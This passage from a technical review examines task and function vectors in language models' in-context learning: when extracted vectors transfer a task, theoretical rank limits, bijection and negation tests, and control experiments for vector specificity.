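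The model therefore seems to compare examples before combining them. In most of the ambiguous tasks, this comparison improved the vector mainly by directing attention to the clear examples. Changes in the information the heads read from the examples helped less consistently. A single clear example could improve the vector more than several ambiguous ones, so the number of examples only roughly predicts how reliably a prompt will trigger the task.

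### Whether the vectors converge

In Gemma 3, vectors from different prompts for the same task varied less and usually became shorter as the number of examples grew. The averaging model above predicts both changes, since removing noise reduces both the spread and the length.

But variance would also fall if the vectors shrank. Multiplying every vector by 0.9 lowers their variance by 19% without making their directions more alike. Cosines between individual vectors would distinguish the two explanations, because they rise when noise averages out and don't change when vectors shrink.

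In some of the Qwen3 models, variance across prompts tended to rise with more examples, even though the vectors generally became more effective. Falling variance therefore isn't a dependable sign of a better vector.

*Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) compared function vectors from prompts with 4 to 10 examples in Llama 2 7B. The cosine between vectors from prompts that differed by one example, such as four and five, approached 1 as the number of examples grew. This is weaker evidence of convergence than it sounds, because small changes can add up. If each of the six steps had a cosine of 0.99, the first and last vectors could still have a cosine as low as 0.66. Each added example is also a smaller part of a longer prompt, so consecutive vectors should become more alike anyway.

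More examples may even make the vectors for different tasks harder to tell apart. *Assessing the Limits of In-Context Learning beyond Functions using Partially Ordered Relation* (2025) used three tasks about order relations, such as whether one number divides another. In t-SNE plots of hidden-state vectors from Pythia 2.8B, the clusters were well separated with up to 30 examples but increasingly overlapped as the number rose to 100. This evidence is limited by the usual problems with t-SNE plots, and because the ten vectors for each number of examples all came from the same demonstrations, with different queries. It is a reason not to assume that the improvement up to 32 examples continues indefinitely, but showing that the vectors had become worse would require injecting them.

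### Counting and other tasks that fail to transfer

The two exceptions in Gemma 3 were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. In the colour task, the correct answer for "snake, gold, indigo" is "two". The models got much better at both tasks with more examples, but the vectors recovered less than half of the models' accuracy even with 32 examples.

Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to track intermediate results, which it may spread over several tokens and layers. Alternatively, the vector may be adequate, but injecting it can't restart the process. Overwriting the stream also erases what earlier layers computed at that token, so adding the vector might work better.

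The Qwen3 results suggest that difficulty keeping track doesn't explain every failure. Four tasks failed the same 50% test at every model size. Two involved counting, but the other two, translating from English to French and picking the first of five words, need no running total. Translation out of English was also the most common weakness in the large replication by Da Silva and colleagues, so some of these failures may come from the extraction method or from how a particular model stores the task.

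The 50% threshold is also lenient for tasks with few possible answers. When the task is to count the colours in a list of three items, the answer can only be zero, one, two or three. If all four were equally common, a vector that only made the model write one of them would be right 25% of the time. That is already 42% of the accuracy of a model that scores 60% with examples.

### Longer answers

Most tests of task vectors ask for a single word. Li and colleagues also tried tasks with several outputs, such as giving the antonyms of three words or reversing a list. They injected the vector once, at the colon before the answer, and scored each output separately. They looked only at queries where the model got every output right when given eight examples, to exclude answers it couldn't have given anyway.

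Accuracy fell with each successive output. When the task was to give the first, middle and last of five words, the vector enabled the model to give only the first. The drop was largest when the outputs required different tasks. For "opponent, iDisk", where the correct answer is "ally, Apple", the vector made the model give the antonym but not the company.

The effect lasted somewhat longer when the model had to repeat one task or rearrange a whole list. Li and colleagues infer that each vector covers a small, self-contained task. But once the model has written "rise" as the antonym of "fall", that answer works like a demonstration for the next word. The effect may therefore last longer on repeated tasks because the earlier answers show the task, rather than because the vector covers all three words.

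For the mixed tasks, the researchers then looked for the vectors of the later outputs. They injected new vectors at the commas between answers, taken either from the colon before the first answer or from the matching comma in a prompt with eight examples. The table gives the accuracy of the answer right after the comma, and of any answers after that:

| Model | Colon vector, next answer | Comma vector, next answer | Comma vector, later answers |
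|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 45.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.4% | 29.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.3% | 41.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.3% | 19.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% | 29.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.4% | 24.8% | 1.6% |

A usable vector for the second task appears at the comma just before the second answer, so someone reading only the colon would have missed it. These accuracies are still lower than for the same kinds of task done alone, possibly because part of the information remains at the colon.

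The vector for the first answer also changes when that answer is part of a longer task. In a t-SNE plot of vectors from the largest Gemma 3 model, those for a single antonym, for three antonyms and for an antonym followed by other tasks formed separate but nearby clusters. The vector may contain some information about the later outputs, even if that isn't enough to produce them. But the longer tasks also have several words in each query, which alone could separate the clusters. Adding two unused words to the single-antonym queries would show how much of the difference comes from the larger task.

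## Theory and training experiments: why one vector is enough for some tasks only

Injected vectors did badly on counting and on prompts that ask for several different answers. These failures may come from the extraction method, but there may also be tasks that no single vector can represent. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that such tasks exist. They conjecture that an injected vector works like one demonstration made by mixing the real ones, and derive from this a kind of task on which it should fail.

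### A vector that acts as one demonstration

Dong and colleagues begin with a transformer simple enough to analyse. A task is a matrix $W$, an input is a random list of numbers $x$, and the correct output is $y = Wx$. The model has no multilayer perceptrons, and its attention is linear, so each head weights tokens by raw dot products, without the softmax that makes ordinary attention weights positive and sum to 1.

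Earlier work had established what one such layer learns to do when each token holds a whole pair. Up to a constant, it predicts

$$\hat y = \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{test}}) = W' x_{\text{test}}, \qquad W' = \sum_i y_i x_i^{\top}$$

A demonstration therefore gets more weight when its input resembles the query. $W'$ is also the estimate that one step of gradient descent from zero would give.

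Real prompts spread each pair over several tokens, so Dong and colleagues gave the input, the arrow and the output a token each. They then looked for critical points, which are settings of the weights where the gradient of the training loss vanishes. At the ones they describe, the first layer joins each input to its output, which restores the simpler format. It also writes a weighted mix of all the demonstrations at each arrow:

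$$x_v = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad y_v = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$$

Copying that arrow's activation into a prompt with only a query gives the model one demonstration, the pair $(x_v, y_v)$. The next layer then estimates

$$W' = y_v x_v^{\top}$$

The model adds up one product per pair when it has the real demonstrations, but multiplies two sums when it has the vector. The product of those sums is a rank-one matrix, which sends every input to some point on a single line.

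The theorem relies on the strong assumptions that attention can look forwards as well as backwards and that the weights have a block structure chosen in advance. It shows only that such critical points exist, so training might end somewhere else. Dong and colleagues trained small models in which the weights that control attention by position matched the prediction, but they had fixed the form of the other weights.

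The theory also doesn't fully explain why the vectors form. They don't make the linear model more accurate, since it does equally well on prompts without arrows. Dong and colleagues prove that the vectors help if training randomly deletes tokens, because each vector then works as a backup copy of the demonstrations. But large models are often trained without such deletion, and Dong and colleagues only suggest that position encodings and normalisation disturb the activations in a similar way.

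### The limit in two dimensions

Take a task that swaps two vectors, with the demonstrations (1, 0) → (0, 1) and (0, 1) → (1, 0). Adding one product per pair gives

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has rank two and performs the swap exactly. Now mix the demonstrations with equal weights. The inputs add up to (1, 1), and so do the outputs, so the mixed pair is (1, 1) → (1, 1) and

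$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both inputs now give (1, 1), and the model can't tell them apart.

Other weights don't solve the problem, because with weights $a$ and $b$ the first input gives $a(b, a)$ and the second gives $b(b, a)$, which lie on the same line. This agrees with the paper's general statement that a rank-one matrix can send $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$ only if $y = x$ or $y = -x$. This is because both $x$ and $y$ are outputs of the matrix, so they lie on one line and $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix twice multiplies $x$ by $c^2$ and must return $x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1.

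A language model only has to rank the right token first, which is easier than producing an exact vector. With weights 1 and −1, the mixed map sends (1, 0) to (−1, 1) and (0, 1) to (1, −1). Neither output is exact, but the largest entry is in the right place in both. This doesn't work for longer lists of swaps, because the outputs all lie on one line, so their largest entry can be in at most two different positions (ties aside).

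### Tests on real models

A bijection task combines a task with its inverse. In "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", the model has to switch the case of each letter, whichever case it starts in. Every input still has exactly one right answer. Dong and colleagues tested such tasks in the original LLaMA 7B, using hidden-state task vectors from ten demonstrations:

| Task | One way, vector | Other way, vector | Both ways, vector | Both ways, demonstrations |
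|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 91% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| English and French | 84% | 70% | 35% | 54% |
| English and Spanish | 88% | 75% | 43% | 64% |
| Present and "-ing" form | 95% | 97% | 41% | 80% |
| Present and past | 91% | 96% | 33% | 52% |
| Singular and plural | 78% | 89% | 51% | 76% |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 98% | 100% |
| Antonym | – | – | 73% | 83% |

The demonstrations also work less well on most of the two-way tasks, which explains part of the drop in accuracy with the vector. But on the two-way tasks other than copying and antonyms, the vector recovered only 51–67% of the accuracy with demonstrations. In one direction, it recovered at least 84% in all but one case. The case-switching result is the clearest, because the model does the task perfectly with demonstrations. With the vector, it still produces the right letter, but often in the wrong case.

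Dong and colleagues explain the two exceptions algebraically, writing copying as $y = x$ and antonyms as $y = -x$. This explanation is weaker than it looks, because the result about rank-one matrices concerns a single pair. If 26 letters have independent vectors, copying all of them requires a matrix of rank 26. Naming the capitals of fifty countries would also require a high rank, yet task vectors do it well. Taken literally, the rank limit would rule out most of the tasks on which task vectors succeed.

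The limit doesn't apply to large models because they have already learned the capitals, so the vector only has to indicate which relation to use, as a single real demonstration can. The idea that a vector is equivalent to one demonstration could therefore still hold for large models even though the rank limit doesn't. This idea also explains the table without any algebra. "a → A" suggests making letters uppercase but doesn't suggest the reverse, whereas "happy → sad" shows the same relation in either order.

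Results by task family allow a direct check. These are accuracies for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA:

| Task family | Vector, no demonstrations | One demonstration | Two demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, such as capitals | 69% | 70% | 79% |
| Letters and lists | 86% | 74% | 85% |
| Translation | 74% | 58% | 76% |
| Grammar and antonyms | 85% | 56% | 77% |
| Bijections | 51% | 45% | 56% |

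The vector matches one demonstration on knowledge tasks and beats it on all the others, by as much as 29 percentage points on grammar. The pattern is similar in Pythia 12B. Some of the advantage comes from reporting the best layer, but a mix of ten demonstrations should also be clearer than one chosen at random. The 2026 conference version of *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* fits these figures better. It renames the conjecture "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations" and no longer specifies a linear combination when stating it.

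Other evidence supports the idea that the vector mixes information from the demonstrations. Wang and colleagues had earlier rebuilt function vectors quite accurately as weighted sums of vectors from single examples. Dong and colleagues altered one demonstration at a time and found that later ones changed the vector more, as their theory predicts when tokens cannot attend to later tokens. They also traced which tokens influence the answer and found that, at layer 12, the last arrow token drew on the outputs of all the demonstrations. Injection worked best at the next layer, layer 13.

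If one vector acts like one demonstration, several vectors should help more than one. Dong and colleagues therefore put a separate vector at every arrow of a few-shot prompt. With four demonstrations and no vectors, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 67.2% on bijections. Adding a vector at the last arrow raised this to 70.4%, and adding vectors at all five arrows raised it to 72.5%. The corresponding scores for Pythia were 57.9%, 59.4% and 60.3%. These gains are small, and the comparison with plain demonstrations is unfair because each vector adds information from ten further examples.

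The linear theory predicts that all arrows contribute equally, so the extra vectors should have helped much more than they did. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last arrow can draw on the whole prompt. In a much larger set of tasks, Tikhonov and colleagues similarly found that complex tasks depended on several vectors for separate subtasks.

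### Prompts that mix several tasks

An older experiment suggests what a vector from a two-way prompt might contain. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) used prompts that mixed examples of several tasks, so that a query had several valid answers. In one prompt, the examples gave sums in digits and in three languages. For 91 + 83, Llama 3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 52%, 22%, 13% and 11%.

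They then extracted task vectors from mixed prompts in Llama 3 8B. In a two-dimensional projection, a prompt with equal numbers of examples from two tasks gave a vector roughly halfway between the vectors for those tasks. The researchers had chosen the projection to separate the tasks, so it can't show whether the mixed vectors also differ in some other direction.

A stronger test was to build the mixture by hand:

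$$v_\lambda = \lambda v_1 + (1-\lambda) v_2$$

Injecting $v_\lambda$, a weighted mix of vectors, only partly reproduced the effect of a mixed prompt. The model assigned probability to the answers of both tasks, but it assigned more to irrelevant answers than it did with the mixed prompt, and the balance between the tasks followed $\lambda$ less closely.

For a bijection, a halfway vector would work poorly. If the prompt with letters in both cases gave a vector midway between "make uppercase" and "make lowercase", the model would be about equally likely to output "d" or "D". It would be right about half the time, which is close to the 55% in LLaMA 7B. Dong and colleagues didn't check where their bijection vectors lie relative to the one-way vectors, although this would be easy to test.

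A model can mix tasks without being trained on mixed prompts. Xiong, Cai and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 86 million parameters to output the character at a fixed position in an eight-character string. Each training prompt contained only one task. When given a prompt with equal numbers of examples for positions two and six, the model split its probability about equally between the two answers.

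### Small models trained from scratch

Training a model from scratch lets researchers control all of its training data. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on three artificial families of tasks. In the simplest, each task is a list of six weights $w$, and the output is the weighted sum $w \cdot x$ of the input $x$. The second family takes the sine of that sum. The third multiplies a whole number by one constant, adds another constant, and takes the remainder after division by 1,000.

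A three-layer model formed a usable vector for the weighted sums. With the vector in place of examples, its mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for a random prediction. The model did somewhat worse with the vector than with the examples.

Finding a vector depended on the prompt format. A vector formed when outputs directly followed inputs, and the researchers read it at the output tokens. When they put a separator between input and output, like the arrow in Hendel's prompts, they found no sign of a vector. They suggest that a large model uses the arrow because it has learned from text what arrows mean, while in their models the separator was just an extra token in a fixed position.

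The vectors also depended on model depth and were clearest in models with three to five layers. In deeper models, no single layer stood out, perhaps because a deeper model can work out the answer from all the examples at once and relies less on a stored summary. In eight-layer models, injecting the vector gave nearly random predictions, even though the models did well on prompts with examples. A model can therefore learn from examples without forming a vector that this kind of extraction can find.

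The number of examples had a related effect. In some models with inputs of five or seven numbers, the vector was clearest at around the fourth example and then dispersed, even though each further example added information about the task.

Yang, Lin and colleagues then changed the training so that a vector would form at a layer of their choice. They added a second term to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{examples}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{vector}}$$

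The first term measures the error on a query that follows examples. The second measures the error on a new query without examples, after the procedure copies the activation at the chosen layer into that query's prompt. The model can lower the second term only by storing its information about the task in that one activation.

This worked in the eight-layer models. With the vector at a middle or late layer, injecting it did nearly as well as giving the examples, and accuracy with examples stayed about the same. Early layers did less well, presumably because the model hadn't yet identified the task.

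The extra term also made some models more robust. When the task changed partway through the prompt, models with a trained vector adapted much better on the whole-number tasks. They also handled wrong labels better in two artificial languages, including in a test where random tokens replaced 4 of 32 answers. Storing the task in one place may help a model discard what earlier examples suggested. For the weighted sums, though, the extra term helped only slightly on unfamiliar tasks.

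### What carries over to large models

The two studies of small models disagree about where the vector forms. In Dong's linear models it forms at the arrow, while in Yang and Lin's it forms only when there is no arrow. The designs differ in many ways, including attention and position encoding. Dong's models can attend in both directions and have a code for each position, while Yang and Lin's attend only backwards and have no position codes. Large language models form vectors at the arrow or colon, which agrees with Dong's theory but may be a coincidence.

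The effect of depth doesn't carry over simply from models trained on equations to models pretrained on text. GPT-J has usable task vectors despite its 28 layers, so vectors don't disperse in every model with more than a few layers. Pretraining on text involves a huge variety of tasks, which may favor a compact summary more than training on one family of equations does. Differences between model families also show that depth alone can't predict whether task vectors work.

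Evidence is more reliable when it comes from the same measurement in small and large models. In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Han and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on artificial tasks and found that it learned to encode the tasks in separable vectors as it learned to apply the right procedure to those vectors. They then checked this pattern in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, and at successive points in the training of OLMo 7B. The quality of the encoding predicted how well the models learned from examples. The link between separable vectors and good performance therefore seems to hold well beyond small models, although it doesn't show that injecting one vector is enough.

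Linear analysis may also approximate real transformers better than their complexity suggests. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* reports that an injected vector's effect travels through the later layers largely linearly. Vectors injected at early layers mostly rotate towards directions that favour the relevant answers, while those injected later mostly change in length. This supports using linear mathematics to follow a vector after injection, but it doesn't support the rank limit, which depends on how the linear model combines demonstrations with the query.

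The same paper found that vectors trained directly were more accurate than extracted ones. Training a vector to switch the case of letters would therefore be a good test of Dong's claim, because a trained vector's failure would be much stronger evidence for a limit on single vectors than an extracted vector's failure.

### A test on negation

Negation is a more natural example than bijections of a task that a vector carries poorly. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* used sentences from reviews, such as "I do not call customer service often". One task was to find the negating word, and the other was to find its scope, the part of the sentence it affects. In this example, the scope runs from "not" to "often".

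The study used GPT-J and Qwen3-4B and scored vectors only on sentences that the model got right with ten demonstrations. At the best layers, vectors for finding the negating word reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3. For finding the negation's scope, accuracy ranged from 0% to 50%, depending on the model, the method and the answer format. Qwen3 gets 76% of the scopes right when it has demonstrations and is allowed to answer by copying out the words, so the scoring covers many sentences.

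Answer length partly explains the poor results, because the effect of one injection fades as the answer goes on. But the vectors also did badly when the answer was only the last word of the scope. Scope depends on the structure of each sentence, and a vector that specifies the task may not be enough to make the model process that structure.

The vectors may have succeeded on the easier task without making the model search for anything. The data contain only three negating words, "not", "no" and "n't", so a vector that mostly promoted "not" might score well. A simple heuristic scored 64.7% on the full test set, slightly more than either model scored with demonstrations. It would be useful to know how the vectors did on just the sentences with "no" or "n't".

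### Replacing the vector with a map

If a fixed vector can't carry a task, one solution is to let the intervention depend on the query. Kwon and colleagues arrived at this from their criterion that a good vector should reproduce the model's probabilities under demonstrations. They record the last token's final hidden state with and without demonstrations for 256 unlabelled queries. They then fit a matrix $M$ that predicts the difference from the state without demonstrations:

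$$h_{\text{with}} - h_{\text{without}} \approx M\,h_{\text{without}}$$

For a new query, the method adds $M h_{\text{without}}$, so each query gets its own vector. The matrix $M$ can have rank up to 256.

On eight classification datasets, Llama 2 13B scored 59.2% without demonstrations and 83.0% with 30. The best of four fixed-vector methods reached 70.2%, while the map reached 79.5%. The difference was largest on a dataset for judging whether a sentence is subjective, where the fixed vectors stayed at about 50%, no better than the bare prompt, and the map scored 78.8%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the map also came closest on all eight datasets to the probabilities the model gives with demonstrations, which is expected because Kwon and colleagues designed it for that.

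These results show that query-dependent changes are useful, but they provide little evidence about what the model represents internally. The map acts after the last layer, when nearly all of the model's computation is done, so it can learn to correct the answer without triggering the task. A transfer experiment hints at this. An extended version of the method let Qwen2.5 7B use maps from the 72-billion-parameter model, which raised its average from 73.6% to 80.0%. But on a dataset of question types, where the larger model does worse with demonstrations, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 84.3% to 71.2%. It seems to have picked up the larger model's mistakes as well as its strengths.

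Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, intervene inside the attention heads instead. Their starting point is an exact identity. When a prompt has demonstrations, a head's output is

$$u = w\,u' + b$$

Here $u'$ is the output the head would have if it couldn't attend to the demonstrations, $w$ is the share of its attention that goes to everything else, and $b$ is what the demonstrations contribute to its output. Suppose a head gives 70% of its attention to the demonstrations, so $w = 0.3$. If $u' = (2, 0)$ and $b = (0, 1)$, its output is 0.3 × (2, 0) + (0, 1) = (0.6, 1). Adding the fixed vector $b$ alone would give (2, 1), because $u'$ would not be scaled down by $w$.

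The identity holds for each prompt separately. To make a reusable task operator, the researchers average $w$ and $b$ over 32 queries and apply the averages to prompts without demonstrations. They do this in every layer, at the template's fixed tokens, the query's words and the generated answer. The averages are the same for every query, but their effect depends on the query because $w$ multiplies the head's current output.

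These are results for four of the eight tasks, all with eight demonstrations:

| Model and task | Hidden-state vector | Function vector | Task operator | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, uppercase | 95% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, translation | 49% | 37% | 67% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B, reversing | 9% | 21% | 60% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B, removing duplicates | 9% | 57% | 66% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, uppercase | 88% | 51% | 100% | 100% |
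| Llama 3.1 8B, translation | 53% | 64% | 72% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reversing | 6% | 6% | 52% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, removing duplicates | 2% | 2% | 28% | 38% |

Fixed vectors nearly match the operator on uppercase in Qwen3-8B but do much worse than it on reversing. The exception is the function vector for removing duplicates, which works fairly well in Qwen3-8B but hardly at all in Llama. Whether a fixed vector is enough for a task can therefore depend on the model.

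The operator's advantage on reversing comes largely from intervening in more places. In Qwen3-4B, the full operator scored 39% on reversing but 8% when restricted to the template tokens, even though it still rescaled the heads' outputs. Scores on translation and uppercase did not fall under the same restriction. This fits the finding of Li and colleagues that some tasks need new information later in the answer, beyond what the colon holds.

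Xiong, Sinha and colleagues also tested the operator's scaling and its added vector separately at the template tokens. With either one alone, accuracy on translation, uppercase and the other short tasks fell to zero. They conclude that both parts are necessary, which is true of their method. But in the same model, an ordinary function vector scores 95% on uppercase, so adding a fixed vector at one layer can work well. Adding one at every layer probably pushes the activations too far when the heads' own outputs aren't scaled down.

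Neither the map nor the operator has been tested on the bijection tasks, where the one-demonstration account's prediction is clearest. Extracting an operator from "a → A, B → b" would show whether rescaling the heads is enough to make the model treat lowercase and uppercase inputs differently.

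## Controls that test whether a stable vector carries the intended task

On the bijection tasks, low accuracy clearly showed that the vectors were failing. But a vector can come out almost identical every time and raise accuracy while making the model do the wrong task. A forum post from August 2026 describes such a case in Llama-3.2-3B.

### Shifting months

Each of the twelve tasks was to move a month forward by a fixed number of places $k$, from 0 to 11. If the demonstrations pair March with June and April with July, $k$ is 3 and the right answer for February is May. The researchers used Todd and colleagues' method to make a function vector for each task.

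They made all twelve vectors six times, each time drawing the demonstrations from a different set of months. The number of demonstrations per prompt stayed the same, so the smaller sets repeated months more often. They then ran three common checks, measuring whether the model could do the task with demonstrations in the prompt, whether two vectors made from separate halves of the prompts pointed the same way, and whether injection raised zero-shot accuracy.

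Vectors from the smaller sets of months were more repeatable than those from all twelve, with cosines of about 0.99 compared with 0.98. Vectors from demonstrations that used only September to December raised zero-shot accuracy from 8% to 26%. However, 95% of the model's outputs with these vectors were a month next to the one in the query, split about evenly between the month before and the month after.

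For a shift of 5 and the query "February", the right answer is July, but the model writes "January" or "March", so accuracy on this shift is close to zero. The 26% is an average over all twelve shifts, three of which are much easier for such a vector because the correct answer is the query itself (shift of 0), the next month (shift of 1) or the previous month (shift of 11).

Without a vector, the model repeats the query, which is right only for a shift of 0, so its accuracy is 1/12, or 8%. If the vectors for shifts of 0, 1 and 11 always worked and the other nine never did, accuracy would triple to 3/12, or 25%, which is very close to the published figure.

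To expose this, the researchers compared the intended answer with the neighbouring months:

$$\text{margin} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{k=2}^{10}\big[P_k(\text{right month}) - P_k(\text{neighbour of the query})\big]$$

$P_k$ is the share of outputs of each kind when the vector for shift $k$ is injected. The sum leaves out shifts of 0, 1 and 11, where a neighbour is correct or nearly correct. A margin of 1 means the model always gives the right month, and −1 means it always gives a neighbour. For example, if 3 of 12 outputs are right and 6 are neighbours, the margin for that shift is (3 − 6)/12 = −0.25. A model that wrote months at random would score −0.08, because two of the 12 months are neighbours and only one is right, so a value just below zero isn't a sign of the wrong task.

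| Months used in the demonstrations | Distinct months per prompt | Accuracy with demonstrations, hardest shift | Margin of the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 8.6 | 38% | +0.35 |
| Nine | 7.1 | 44% | +0.34 |
| January to June | 4.9 | 83% | −0.31 |
| July to December | 4.9 | 81% | −0.46 |
| January to April | 3.0 | 61% | −0.70 |
| September to December | 3.0 | 54% | −0.94 |

The researchers also tried 672 injection settings on the failing vectors, varying the layer and strength, and none gave a positive margin. In the large replication, searching for better settings made many failing function vectors work, but it didn't help here.

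### Why less variety helped the model and spoiled the vector

Accuracy was higher with fewer months in the demonstrations, probably because the model had fewer plausible answers to confuse. Accuracy didn't drop on query months that never appeared in the demonstrations, so the model wasn't just copying pairs from the prompt. It had inferred the shift, even though the vector didn't contain it.

The post suggests that a few repeated examples don't fully determine the task, so the vector defaults to a familiar one such as naming the next month. This explanation doesn't fit well, because a single pair such as January and June already rules out "next month", and the model's own answers show that it didn't mistake the task. It seems more likely that information about the size of the shift reached the answer by a route outside the selected heads.

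Such a loss is easy to miss because one component, shared by the vectors for all twelve shifts, made up 80–95% of them. The size of the shift was only a small correction to that component, so two vectors that both lack the correction will still have a very high cosine similarity. When prompts are less varied, averages over separate halves of them should also agree better, whatever task the averages carry.

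The researchers attribute the failures to the number of distinct months, but all four failing sets were also runs of consecutive months, while neither of the two successful sets was. Testing vectors from six months scattered across the year would show whether the number of months or their being consecutive matters.

The evidence comes from one forum post about one model and one family of tasks. It also depends on one extraction method, because hidden-state task vectors failed on the middle shifts even with all twelve months. The researchers chose the margin after looking at the outputs, so the margin needs to be tested on new tasks. Still, one clear case is enough to show that a vector can pass all three checks and carry the wrong task.

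### Comparing with other vectors of the same length

Injecting another task's vector as a control doesn't require a guess about which wrong task the tested vector might carry, as the margin does. Nadaf's study of rewording lacked this control. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) used it on two function vectors, one for English to Spanish in a Llama model and one for the past tense in a Qwen model.

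They started from prompts with scrambled demonstrations and measured how much each vector raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to an alternative. As a reference, they copied the last token's activations from the intact prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer. A score of 1 means the vector improved this measure as much as the reference did.

The Llama vector scored 0.82, and none of four other vectors of the same length scored above 0.09. The Qwen vector scored 0.54, but three of its comparison vectors scored higher, between 0.61 and 0.67. Two of these were differences between intact and scrambled past-tense prompts, so they should carry the task. The third was the function vector for another task. A random vector of the same length scored only 0.18, so comparing with random vectors alone would have made the past-tense vector look specific to its task.

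Shih and colleagues also compared each vector's length with the size of the natural change in the last token's activation between scrambled and intact prompts. The Llama vector was 26 times as long as the typical natural change, and the Qwen vector 77 times. When shortened to the natural length, each vector produced less than 2% of the reference effect. Copying the intact prompt's activation at that one layer also had almost no effect.

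This seems to conflict with Hendel and colleagues' results, where overwriting one activation restored most of the accuracy. The choice of layer may explain the difference. Shih and colleagues injected at layers 7 and 8, where the last token's activation may not yet contain much information about the task, while Hendel and colleagues chose the layer where overwriting worked best. Still, Shih and colleagues' result means a function vector can succeed without reproducing the model's normal activation at that point.

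A further test kept the task but swapped the answer labels. The models followed the new labels, but the vector's effect did not reverse, and part of it stayed with the same literal word. If the vector carried only the task, its effect should have changed to match the new labels.

Apart from some additional checks, these tests cover one task in each model, and Shih and colleagues picked settings where steering was strong. The results show that specificity can differ greatly between models, but they don't show how often it is missing.

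### Moving a computation into another prompt

Other controls concern the prompt an activation comes from. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether individual heads carry a computation, such as adding hours to a time, in a form that works in another prompt. The study tested instruction-tuned Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on five families of questions, about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times.

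Quirke first found heads whose removal damaged one family more than the others. Simple classifiers identified a prompt's family from these heads' outputs with 76–93% accuracy. In many cases, restoring a removed head's original output at the prompt's tokens repaired most of the damage. The last test copied the head's output from a prompt for one operation into a prompt for the opposite operation. If the output carries the operation, the answer should change accordingly.

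Several controls help to interpret that change:

| Source of the copied activation | What it means if the effect is just as large |
|---|---|
| A prompt with the same computation as the receiving prompt, worded or filled in differently | The activation carries other content of the source prompt |
| A prompt with the same answer but a different computation | The activation carries the answer |
| A random change of matching size | Any disturbance that large has the effect |
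| The receiving prompt itself | The copying procedure is at fault |

Tests of Qwen on time questions show why these controls matter. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.9, and restoring the most important head repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. Copying that head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, which more than triples its probability. The rise was 1.34 when the source prompt required the same computation as the receiving prompt, so the 1.21 rise doesn't show that the head transferred addition.

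The head is in the model's first layer, where it has access to little more than the individual tokens, so it makes sense that it would carry the prompt's content and not an operation. Elsewhere the copied outputs had almost no effect, as for dates in Mistral, or moved the answer the wrong way, as in one of the comparison tests on Llama, and no tested head cleanly transferred its computation.

Quirke ran the full set of controls in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question family, and each family had just 25 questions. Quirke also chose the heads by how much damage removing them caused, alone or in groups of up to five. The results therefore provide little evidence about a function vector made from a different and often larger set of heads.

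A separate test is closer to task-vector experiments because it used the residual stream. In problems of the form $(a \pm b) \times c$, plus and minus are clearly separable in Qwen's activations. Adding the direction that separates them never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way.

Quirke tested whether the method could detect a transfer by using a known function vector, made from demonstrations of a comparison task. When prompts left the task unspecified, the vector raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80%. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, success was 0% with or without the vector.

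The negative results on heads are weak evidence that the heads carry nothing reusable, because they all come from prompts that specify a competing operation, where even a working function vector failed. However, Todd and colleagues' antonym vector often overrode an explicit request for a synonym. A success rate is hard to interpret without a description of what the receiving prompt already specifies.

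Quirke also trained three small transformers to add and subtract that differed only in their random starting point. All three learned the task perfectly, but only one stored the choice of operation in a compact form at the token that specifies it. In that model, adding a vector switched the operation 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest control vector of the same length. Models with equal accuracy can therefore differ in how accessibly they represent a task.

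Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, had models sort sentences into two classes with invented labels. Replacing one example sentence with one from the other class, while keeping its label, changed the log-probability margin between the labels by 2.87. Replacing it with another sentence from the same class changed the margin by only 0.08, so the large effect came from the class, not the wording. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) copies activations from a prompt with the same rule but entirely different tokens. Any effect that remains can't depend on the original tokens, as we would want from a vector that carries an abstract rule.

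### A transfer test with criteria fixed in advance

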